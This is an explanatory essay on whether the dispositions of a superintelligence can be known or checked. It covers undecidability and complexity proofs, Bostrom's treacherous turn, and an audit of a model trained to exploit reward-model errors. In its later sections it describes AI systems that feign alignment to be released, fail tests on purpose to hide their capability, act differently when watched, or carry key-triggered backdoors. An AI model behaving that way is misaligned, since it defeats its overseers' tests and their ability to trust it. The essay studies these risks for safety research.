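# Is the risk from superintelligence unknown or unknowable, and could an alien mind be hostile to humans?

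## What separates an unknown risk from an unknowable one?

A superintelligence is an AI that vastly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set this standard, now the usual one, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, doesn't meet it because it was good only at chess. A corporation doesn't meet it either, because its parts are too loosely connected to count as one intellect.

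Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, and some of the people doing the work admit that they do not fully understand the systems they already have. A stronger claim is that the makers of a superintelligence might not know what it is disposed to do and might have no way to find out. If they could find out, the remedy is research, but if they could not, people will have to decide without that knowledge whether to build it.

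A disposition is what a system would tend to do across situations, including ones it has never met. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile, and its owner knows this because other glasses have broken. The dispositions that matter most in an AI concern alignment, which means trying to do what is right by human standards or what its developers intend. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment concerns whether the AI tries to reach the goal that people give it. Value alignment concerns whether it holds to high-level principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Tests in familiar situations can reveal a good deal about goal alignment but much less about value alignment.

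The difficulty starts with how companies make AI, which Pachocki describes as "grown more than designed". A language model uses a huge network of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are nonsense. A training program compares each prediction with the real continuation, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes, repeating the process over a vast body of text. In later stages the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another AI) scores the results, and similar small adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People choose the data, the scoring and the method of adjustment, but nobody writes the rules that determine the finished model's behaviour.

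### Three grades of ignorance

A fact about such a system is *unknown* if nobody has established it but a feasible investigation would. For example, whether a particular model will refuse a particular request in Portuguese is unknown until somebody tries it.

A fact is *unknowable in practice* if a method for finding it exists in theory but needs more time, computing power or understanding than people have before they must decide. Suppose a developer wanted to check a model's reply to every possible input of 1,000 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The check is possible in theory because the number of inputs is finite, but that number has about 4,700 digits, so no computer that anyone could build could finish it.

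A fact is *unknowable in principle* if no method could establish it, however much time and computing power we had. The standard example comes from Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) builds on results like this. It also grants that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are, for all practical purposes, confident in them.

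It is easy to mistake one grade for another. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) (roughly, "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, accuses Pachocki of passing off what empirical science has not yet worked out as unknowable in principle. It argues that people control the data, the optimizer and the switch that stops the training, and that they may be able to control something even if nobody can explain it.

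The accusation does not quite fit what Pachocki wrote. He claims that the field has no satisfactory theory of generalization (how what a system learned in training carries over to situations unlike the training) and is unlikely to develop one soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. The word "soon" makes this a claim about what is unknowable in practice. Still, the article's distinction is real, though where the line falls depends on the deadline. A question that would take ten years of research to settle is merely unknown to a company that can wait that long, but unknowable in practice to one that plans to build the system in two years.

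### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew a different distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. For example, an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn this year without knowing which ones. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. Economists now use the term "Knightian uncertainty" when no well-founded probabilities are available.

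Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty does not match the three grades. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, the moment a single radium atom will decay is unknowable in principle, but physicists know the odds very precisely, so this is pure risk. Before a new type of aircraft makes its first test flight, nobody has sound odds that a hidden flaw will bring it down, so this is uncertainty, even though testing can find the flaw.

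For now, a first superintelligence is an uncertainty in Knight's sense, because there are no earlier cases to count. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, applies the same idea to human extinction generally in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome by its probability, so it is harder to use when nobody can specify the probabilities. Leigh would still use it, because without it there would be no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

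### Four things one may fail to know

Someone who says that nobody can know what a superintelligence will do may mean its next action, the outcome it will cause, its dispositions, or the probability of catastrophe.

In a game against a stronger player, the outcome can be predictable even when the moves are not. A beginner at chess cannot predict a good program's next move, but can predict that the program will win. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, makes a similar forecast in *The Problem* (2024). It expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and this forecast does not depend on predicting any particular action the superintelligence would take.

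In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen explains that the steps from superintelligence to extinction are hard to supply because any path a human can describe in detail by definition requires no superhuman intelligence. Nielsen does not conclude that nothing can be foreseen. A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that two and two make five, and such limits constrain what it does even when humans cannot predict its plans.

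*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, attributes the threat in his argument to a predictably fast rise to superintelligence combined with goals that nobody can predict. A confident forecast of the outcome may therefore include no account of the AI's motive. An AI is hostile if it wants people harmed or treats them as enemies. It is indifferent if it gives their welfare no weight, though it may still harm them as a side effect of something else.

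Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make as well as on the machine, and a single figure hides those choices. Knight had noticed long before that people facing a one-off decision tend to express a mere opinion as odds, then feel about it as they would about any other probability. Many published figures for AI catastrophe look like opinions of this kind, though how much weight they deserve is disputed.

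| What one may fail to know | What would settle it | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Running an exact copy of the system on the same input | What it would do on other inputs |
| The outcome | Knowing what it aims at and that it is able to get it | The steps on the way |
| The dispositions | A theory of generalization, or tests that cover every kind of situation that matters | Which situations it will in fact meet |
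| The probability of catastrophe | The dispositions, together with sound estimates of how people will use and restrict the system | Whether the catastrophe happens |

### A danger that physicists could calculate

As the one exception to his rule about unique cases, Knight counted an event as a risk if somebody could calculate a real probability for it, though he thought this rarely happened in business. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos came close to such a case when some of them asked whether the heat of the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion, so there were no statistics.

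The worry was that nitrogen nuclei in the air could be driven together hard enough to fuse, and that the energy released would heat the surrounding air enough to burn too, spreading the fire around the planet. Emil Konopinski worked on the problem during the war, and Hans Bethe and Edward Teller checked the result before the first test in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946).

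At each temperature, the three physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which the air loses energy, chiefly because fast electrons give off radiation that escapes. They called the losses divided by the gains the safety factor. The fire can sustain itself only if this factor falls below one, and they found that it stayed above one at every temperature. It fell to about 1.6 as the air grew hotter, but reaching those temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration.

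No one had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that the nuclei react about as often as their size permits, and they used the most dangerous value wherever else they were in doubt. Their conclusion held even under those assumptions. They still called for further work at the end, because the argument was complex and had little experimental basis.

They had a safety margin, not a probability of disaster, but later accounts supply one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relates as fact that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of disaster at three in a million and that the calculated risk came out lower. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which names the probability of losing control of a superintelligence the "Compton constant", calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as three in a hundred thousand, ten times as high. The physicist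 Adrian Kent traced the number to an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck, and wrote in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. Kent's doubt seems well placed, because a ratio of 1.6 shows that the air will not burn if the physics is right but doesn't measure the chance that the physics is wrong.

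The programmer Maciej Cegłowski opened *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about AI, with the same episode. He said the physicists could trust their predictions because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. A similar calculation about an AI's dispositions would need a counterpart to each part of theirs. The counterpart to the safety factor would be a measurable quantity with a known danger line, such as how often a system acts against its developers' intentions in a way that does serious harm. The counterpart to the theory of the reactions would be a law of generalization that gives this quantity for situations outside the training. The calculation would also need a ceiling to use where there was too little data to apply the law, just as the size of the nucleus set a ceiling on how often nitrogen reacts. Finally, it would need a limit on how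 far the system's circumstances could depart from those in which people had studied it, just as there was a limit on how much any bomb then planned could heat the air.

Developers can already measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they lack a law for predicting from the result how it will behave outside the test. Unlike nitrogen, a capable model may also act differently when it believes that people are watching. This is why Pachocki wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe they are being supervised.

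A company can read every weight in its own model exactly, and the arithmetic that turns the weights into an answer is simple. But knowing a system's parts and basic laws is not always enough to work out how the whole system behaves. Physicists have long had the equation that governs the particles in water, but as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, they had not yet derived from it the equations that describe how water flows.

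Nielsen adds that some facts could not be derived even from a perfect theory with unlimited computing power. Physics alone would not show that humans in particular use DNA, because that is an accident of history that somebody had to discover by observation. What a particular model learned from its training data is the same kind of accident. The record of that history is much better than the one biologists have, since the company that trained the model can keep the data, the weights and copies from every stage of training.

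## Can it be proved that a superintelligence is unpredictable or uncheckable?

A complete record of a model's training would be little help if nobody could, even in theory, work out from it how the model will behave. Some computer scientists think this would be true of a superintelligence, and they have offered proofs. Some of the proofs are about predicting what it will do next, and others are about checking whether its behaviour would be acceptable in every possible situation, which comes much closer to knowing its dispositions.

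### Predicting a smarter agent

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces the problem to science fiction. Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician, wrote in 1993 that writers who tried to extrapolate technology had run into "an opaque wall across the future". A writer can say that a character is more intelligent than any human, but still has to come up with the character's ideas.

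Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, took up the point in two 2008 essays, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. One of his examples is a weak player's game against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. The weak player cannot predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that Kasparov will win, and Yudkowsky argues that believing in Kasparov's skill amounts to predicting that outcome. Suppose the weak player writes down the odds of each move Kasparov might make, and a machine picks moves at random using those odds. The weak player would find the machine just as hard to predict as Kasparov, but the machine would play badly.

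As an agent gets smarter, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the outcome. Arbital, an online encyclopedia, calls this Vingean uncertainty.

Yampolskiy turns the idea into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. That person could then make the same decisions by following the predictions. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

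Being able to predict a system's decisions does not always make someone as smart as the system. The engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue could have predicted its every move by running a second copy of the program on the same position, without becoming better at chess. The proof therefore applies only to people who rely on their own reasoning and need the answer in time to use it. That is still the case that matters for safety, because a copy of a superintelligence is also a superintelligence, and running it to see what happens may be what people fear.

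The conclusion is also narrow, because it implies only that at least one decision can't be predicted, which could be the choice of a word in a poem or of a way past a firewall. Yampolskiy allows that people may still predict a superintelligence statistically, and do better than chance. He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever rule out an AI that is 100% safe. This needs the further premise that some of the unpredictable actions are dangerous. Actions can be unpredictable and still fall within known limits, as the roll of a die always gives a number from one to six.

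A system's broad behaviour can be predictable even when its details are not. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's claim that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them. He also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied programs of this kind called cellular automata, which change the state of cells on a grid according to fixed rules. They found that they could predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these programs by describing the grid more coarsely, without following every cell.

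The proof's most important limit, for the question of motives, is that it assumes the goals are known. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict an AI's specific actions even when they know its ultimate goals. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that the goals are unknowable. But the reassuring half of Vingean uncertainty, being able to predict the outcome, depends on knowing them. Spectators can predict that Kasparov will win because they know he is trying to. If somebody had bribed him to lose, he would use his skill to lose convincingly, and the spectators would find his moves just as hard to predict. Nobody writes a language model's aims into its code the way Deep Blue's programmers did.

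Bostrom, replying to Vinge, thought that people could predict a good deal about a superintelligence. He expected it to spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suggested that people could predict what the world would look like afterwards by working out which values the AI's creators would hold. This second forecast assumes that the creators can give the AI their values, which they do not yet know how to do. Arbital's contributors give a more modest example of a prediction that does not require knowing the goal. Somebody who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for.

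An AI that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them by finding strategies they miss, because it searches among options that people find hard to explore. Yampolskiy also distinguishes unpredictability from two related limits. An advanced AI might be unable to explain some of its decisions accurately, and people might not understand some of the explanations it could give. People can still check a result despite either limit, just as somebody who cannot follow the reasoning behind a chess move can see that it gives checkmate.

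### A program that defeats its checker

Since a disposition covers situations that a system has never met, a check of it has to cover every input the system might receive. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Gabriel Melo, Marcos Máximo and colleagues explain why no checker could do this for every possible AI. They start by assuming that somebody has already written a "judge", a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Now suppose that somebody has also written a perfect checker. It reads the code of any AI, always finishes, and always reports correctly whether the judge would accept that AI's output on every input. Anyone with access to this checker could write a troublemaker that works as follows:

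1. The troublemaker contains a copy of the checker and can produce a copy of its own code. (Programmers know how to write programs that reproduce themselves, so this is not a problem.)
2. When it receives an input, it runs the checker on its own code.
3. If the verdict is "aligned", it gives an output that the judge rejects.
4. If the verdict is "misaligned", it gives an output that the judge accepts, and it does so for every input.

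Whichever verdict the checker returns is wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist. A different checker might classify the troublemaker correctly, but somebody could write another troublemaker to defeat that checker.

Henry Rice proved a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to decide.

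The proof depends on Turing's result that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program will stop. For any program and input, we can write a second program that silently runs the first on that input and then does something harmful if the first stops. The second program is harmless only if the first runs forever, so a perfect checker for harm would also reveal whether the first stops, which means no algorithm can be such a checker. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* applies a similar construction to an AI that might harm humans.

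These theorems cover all possible programs, including those designed to be hard to check. They do not show that any particular program is uncheckable. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but mathematicians still prove particular theorems.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) goes further, arguing from Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent system of rules for proving facts about arithmetic leaves some of them unprovable. But a machine's ability to run programs with undecidable behavior doesn't make every program it runs undecidable. An office computer can run any program that fits in its memory, including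 ones that are hard to check, but its owner can still check that a particular spreadsheet adds up a column correctly.

### Systems built from proven parts

Melo and colleagues conclude from their theorem that developers should build AIs that come with a proof that they have the desired property, instead of trying to check arbitrary AIs. Developers would start with a few components that have the property and a few ways of combining them that preserve it. Every system built this way would also have the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

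Their simplest example is a guarantee that a computation will finish. An ordinary neural network consists of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, each of which takes a fixed amount of time, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes, whatever its weights. Developers can guarantee some properties of the output in the same way. If they want to read a number as a probability, they can add a last step that forces it to lie between zero and one.

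The same method works for alignment if a judge is available. The system passes each output to the judge and replaces anything the judge rejects with a harmless stock reply. The method is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining one is the main practical difficulty. A judge for probabilities only has to check that a number lies between zero and one, but nobody knows how to write a judge that recognises every harmful business plan.

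An AI agent is usually a language model in a loop that feeds the results of each step into the next. This creates another problem, because the loop might never end even though each step does. A judge that examines one output at a time also can't guarantee anything about the combined effect of a long series of outputs. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building in a counter, or something similar, that always brings the system to a final state. They suggest a limit of around $2^{80}$ steps and about 32 possible final states, few enough for human specialists to study each state.

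The journal version has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). A guarantee that the machine halts makes the question answerable in theory. But it doesn't make the machine aligned, nor does it make the answer practical to compute, as noted in the 2024 version.

### Finite but too large to test

Every real computer has a finite memory, so the strict form of undecidability does not apply to it. Testing a particular model on every possible prompt is impossible only in practice, because there are too many prompts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. If there were a computer for every atom in the observable universe, and each had run a trillion tests a second since the Big Bang, the total would be only about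 $10^{110}$ tests. Running $2^{80}$ tests would cover every prompt of four tokens but not every prompt of five.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues that being finite does little to make a system checkable in practice. He accepts that an exhaustive search can certify one fixed, finite system. But he argues that in the worst case this is "PSPACE-hard", which means at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. He compares it to chess, which has about $10^{44}$ positions. Each has a best move, but no computer could work through them all.

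Gumbau Mezquita's other obstruction concerns certifying that a safety property holds for every possible finite configuration of hardware. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 makes this undecidable, even though each configuration is finite. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI needs such a certificate because it might modify itself into a configuration nobody has checked. That seems too demanding, because no actual AI will pass through every possible configuration, and its developers need a guarantee only for the ones it can reach.

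He also claims that no algorithm can tell whether a system certified safe today will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The proof assumes a type of modification that makes at least one safe program unsafe, and applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status through the change. But the theorem covers all programs, including uncertified ones, so the claim about certified ones does not follow. In the paper's own example, a program counts as safe if it answers every question, and the modification removes all its answers except one, so every safe program predictably becomes unsafe.

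A weaker claim is true, namely that certifying a program as safe does not guarantee that it will stay safe after it is modified. Suppose that a program counts as safe if its first answer is harmless, and that each modification deletes the first answer so that the second takes its place. Certifying the first answer then gives no information about the second, and no single method can determine for every program whether the second is harmless. Developers could avoid the problem by permitting only a few types of modification, or by stopping the system after each change to check it again. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the first option would limit the system's ability to improve itself and the second would cause delays. He also applies the argument to AIs that supervise other AIs, since a supervisor capable enough to audit a general AI would itself need auditing.

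Gumbau Mezquita writes of structural impossibility, but he concedes at the end that no general theorem can settle in advance whether a particular system will ever go wrong in a way its checkers miss, because that is an empirical question.

### What the hardness results assume

If developers can't feasibly test every input, they need a shortcut, such as a mathematical analysis of the network that covers many inputs at once. Complexity theory is the study of when such shortcuts exist. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can confirm a "yes" answer when given evidence for it. The hardest problems in NP are called "NP-complete", and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every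 problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, which would mean that P is not equal to NP, but nobody has proved it.

In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange (2021) studied the problem of deciding whether any permitted input to a network leads to an output in a given set. If that set contains the dangerous outputs, the problem is to decide whether the network can ever misbehave. They showed that this is NP-complete even when the network has only one layer and the descriptions of the inputs and outputs are simple.

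In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao (2025) considers how hard it is to check that a system is safe on every input. He takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and imagines an AI that receives values for those variables. The AI acts safely when the values make the formula true and unsafely when they make it false, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every combination of values. Checking for perfect safety is therefore at least as hard as recognising formulas that are always true, a standard problem that is "coNP-complete". Such problems are the reverse of NP-complete ones in that a "no" can be confirmed quickly, in this case by showing a single unsafe input.

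Gerrit Großmann lists more results of this kind in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026). One concerns a simplified form of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Verifying even simple properties of it is "EXPSPACE-complete", which means the hardest cases need more memory than any fixed power of the problem's size. The proof requires no assumption about P and NP.

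Until October 2026, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must set variables to true or false to meet a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth in the worst case. It is false, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. An internal version of Anthropic's AI, Claude, found the method, and the result is formalized in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

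Any result that assumed the hypothesis has lost its support, but the refutation has no immediate practical use. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP.

None of the results described here depends on the exponential time hypothesis, but some descriptions of them claim more than their assumptions support. Gumbau Mezquita, for example, writes that if P is not equal to PSPACE, some safety checks cannot take less than exponential time. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and there is a large gap between polynomial and exponential time.

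| What is hard to check | Result | Unproved assumption needed to rule out a fast method |
|---|---|---|
| Any property of behaviour, for all programs | Undecidable (Rice; Melo and colleagues) | None |
| A safety property, for all finite configurations | Undecidable (Gumbau Mezquita, using Trakhtenbrot) | None |
| Simple properties of a simplified transformer | EXPSPACE-complete (Großmann reports this) | None |
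| One fixed, finite system, for the hardest specifications | PSPACE-hard (Gumbau Mezquita) | P is not equal to PSPACE |
| Whether a simple network can give a certain output | NP-complete (Sälzer and Lange) | P is not equal to NP |
| Whether a system is safe on every input | coNP-complete (Yao) | P is not equal to NP |

### Worst cases and real systems

All these results concern the worst case. A problem can be NP-complete even if most of the cases people meet in practice are easy. Großmann acknowledges that the results do not imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify. He still thinks the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold in rare situations as well as typical ones.

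Rare situations matter more when an AI makes many decisions. Yao calculates that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure, would fail about every 11.6 days. He argues that highly capable AIs will need a failure rate at least this low, and that checking whether they have one is intractable.

His theorem does not establish this. It applies when the tolerated error rate is smaller than the rate a single bad combination of values would produce. With 30 variables, one bad combination gives an error rate of about one in a billion, but a computer can easily try all billion combinations. With 1,000 variables, nobody can try them all, but one bad combination gives an error rate of about one in $10^{301}$, far lower than Yao or anyone else demands. For looser standards, random testing works. If a system passes three million randomly chosen tests,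 its developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million, provided the tests resemble real use and the developers can recognise a failure.

Yao's best reply is that real use may not resemble random testing. A capable AI with the wrong goals would look for the rare situations where its safeguards fail, so an input that almost never comes up by chance might come up often. The difficulty of checking an AI therefore depends partly on its goals, which are what the check was supposed to find out.

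Some of Yao's other arguments are weaker. He claims to prove that the safe settings of a network's weights have "measure zero", which would mean that randomly chosen weights had no chance of being safe. The proof shows that a small change can make a network slightly less safe, but a network that is safer than it needs to be could become slightly less safe and still be safe enough. In his own experiment, 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen policies met the safety threshold, when none should have if the safe settings had measure zero.

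He also describes an AI with a hidden trigger based on a secret key. The argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, meaning functions whose output nobody can quickly distinguish from random noise without the key. His trigger makes the AI act catastrophically on about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it. The idea works better if the trigger is so rare that only somebody with the key would find it.

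The troublemaker program's purpose also matters, because its author has seen the checker and writes the program to defeat it. Developers have the opposite aim and could choose a design because it is easy to check. But companies now train models for performance, and nothing in that process favours models that people can verify. A model that behaves differently when it recognises that people are testing it would also partly resemble the troublemaker.

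Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to use the developers' freedom of choice. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that puts a limit on the chance of an unacceptable one. Großmann treats it as an important counterargument to his position, but objects that the guarantee holds only if the specification and the model are right, and that a sufficiently accurate model of an open and changing world is a lot to assume.

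## How much can developers find out about the dispositions of their models?

Without a proof of a model's dispositions, developers have to rely on evidence, and the easiest evidence to collect is the model's past behaviour. But any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many different goals.

Suppose a man drinks tea every morning although coffee is available. Most people would conclude that he prefers tea. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why his behaviour alone does not justify that conclusion. They describe an agent as a pair of things: a reward function, which scores each action by how much the agent wants it, and a planner, which turns the scores into a choice. The planner includes any flaws in the agent's reasoning. At least three pairs lead to the same breakfast:

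| What the man wants | How he chooses | What he drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Tea (tea scores 1, coffee 0) | Takes the highest score | Tea |
| Coffee (tea scores −1, coffee 0) | Takes the lowest score, by a consistent mistake | Tea |
| Nothing in particular (both score 0) | Takes tea whatever the scores | Tea |

Watching him for longer would not help, because the proof assumes the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, and all three explanations still fit.

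Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any pair that reproduces the man's behaviour must contain all the information in that behaviour, and pairs like the three in the table contain hardly anything else. A realistic account of a person contains much more, such as how far an irrelevant number can sway what he will pay for wine or for chocolate. It is therefore longer, and a preference for simplicity counts against it. Reversing both the scores and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the realistic account is also about as simple as its exact opposite. (Part of this is conjecture. They argue that realistic accounts are more complex but do not prove it.)

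They were studying how an AI could learn what humans want, but people who study an AI face a similar problem. As long as the agent's reasoning stays the same, the rival explanations predict the same actions, so somebody who knew all its dispositions could predict what it would do without knowing its goal. The explanations predict different actions once the reasoning improves. The man who wanted coffee would stop drinking tea if somebody corrected his mistake. A model that deletes a customer's files may have made a mistake or may have wanted them gone. Making the model smarter would fix the mistake, but if the model wanted the files gone, it would get better at deleting them.

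Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People often agree about one another's goals because they share assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. Nobody can learn these assumptions from observation alone, and it is less clear which ones to use for an AI.

### Rules that differ only in the future

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that tests cannot show exactly what a language model has learned. He compares a rule of telling humans the truth with a rule of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lying after that. Everything a model did before that date fits both rules equally well. That date has passed, but the same comparison can be made with a later one.

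No safety test has put a model in real control of humanity, so developers can only simulate such situations and hope that the results carry over. Arvan thinks research into a model's inner workings has the same weakness, because researchers can examine the model in only a tiny share of the situations it might face. He concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion of success. He believes developers can get adequately aligned behaviour only as societies get it from people, through policing, military force and social incentives.

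Arvan is right that infinitely many misaligned rules fit the evidence so far, but the same problem arises in every science. Infinitely many laws of gravity agree with all observations to date and differ from tomorrow onwards, and physicists don't treat them as equally likely. The existence of infinitely many misaligned rules doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Arvan's remedy also relies on the kind of inference he rejects, since police have to judge from past behaviour what will deter somebody in future.

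A better reason to treat an AI differently from gravity is that an AI with aims of its own might behave well only because it expects people to inspect the results.

### If good behaviour might be a pretence

Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn". Critics had suggested keeping a new AI in a closed, simulated environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many trials. Bostrom replied that an unfriendly AI that was intelligent enough would behave well to get released. It might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become.

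John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compares this reply to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not permit suffering that serves no greater good, and that some suffering, such as that of a deer burning to death unseen in a forest, seems to serve none. Sceptical theists answer that suffering that seems pointless may not be, because God may have reasons that human minds are too limited to grasp. Bostrom similarly appeals to the gap between human intelligence and the AI's to argue that an AI that seems safe may not be.

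Critics of sceptical theism object that a sceptical theist who finds a badly injured child in the woods should have no idea whether to help, because the suffering might be necessary for some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn creates a similar problem, though only for beliefs about AI. If a machine can hide its intelligence, an existing machine might already be doing so. His examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz.

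This leaves Bostrom's readers with a dilemma. They may find the suspicion absurd, because engineers have long relied on testing with reasonable success, and distrusting every good result is like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow. In that case they should drop or revise the idea of the treacherous turn and return to cautious testing. Or they may find the suspicion justified, in which case they should be more worried than Bostrom and stop AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between these positions, but he notes that an AI deserves more suspicion than God in one respect. If God made everything, then everything people see is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas the evidence about a boxed AI comes only from the box.

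How much a model's good behaviour should reassure people depends on how likely a misaligned model would be to behave well too. Suppose developers start with even odds that a model is aligned, and that an aligned model would always pass their tests while a misaligned one would pass one time in ten. If the model passes, the odds that it is aligned rise to ten to one. If a misaligned model would also always pass, the odds stay even, however many tests developers run.

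The dilemma can therefore be resolved, at least for weak systems. Watson's good behaviour was good evidence because it could not have planned a long deception, but the same behaviour from a superintelligence, which could, would be poor evidence. For systems in between, developers need to know how well a model can deceive before they can decide how much to trust its test results. They also need to rule out that it is hiding that ability. Bostrom allowed that there might be a brief moment when an AI has first thought of deceiving people but has not yet hidden the thought. Developers who save copies of a model throughout its training could look for that moment afterwards.

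### What auditors can find

Danaher's sceptic and Arvan's tester mostly judge a model by its behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested how much other evidence adds to what people can learn from behaviour.

The researchers began by giving a language model a secret aim. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second AI that scores its answers, and reward models make mistakes. They first trained their model on documents describing such mistakes, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had acquired the general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

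Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking behaviour that hinted at the objective, and using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates the activity inside a network into concepts that people can often recognise. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data, so it could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

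So people with enough access can sometimes discover a hidden objective that outsiders don't know about. But the game's designers knew the objective and could check the teams' answers. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a commercial model can't tell whether the model has no problem or the audit missed it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* also covered only one model with one planted objective. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to a benchmark that compares auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

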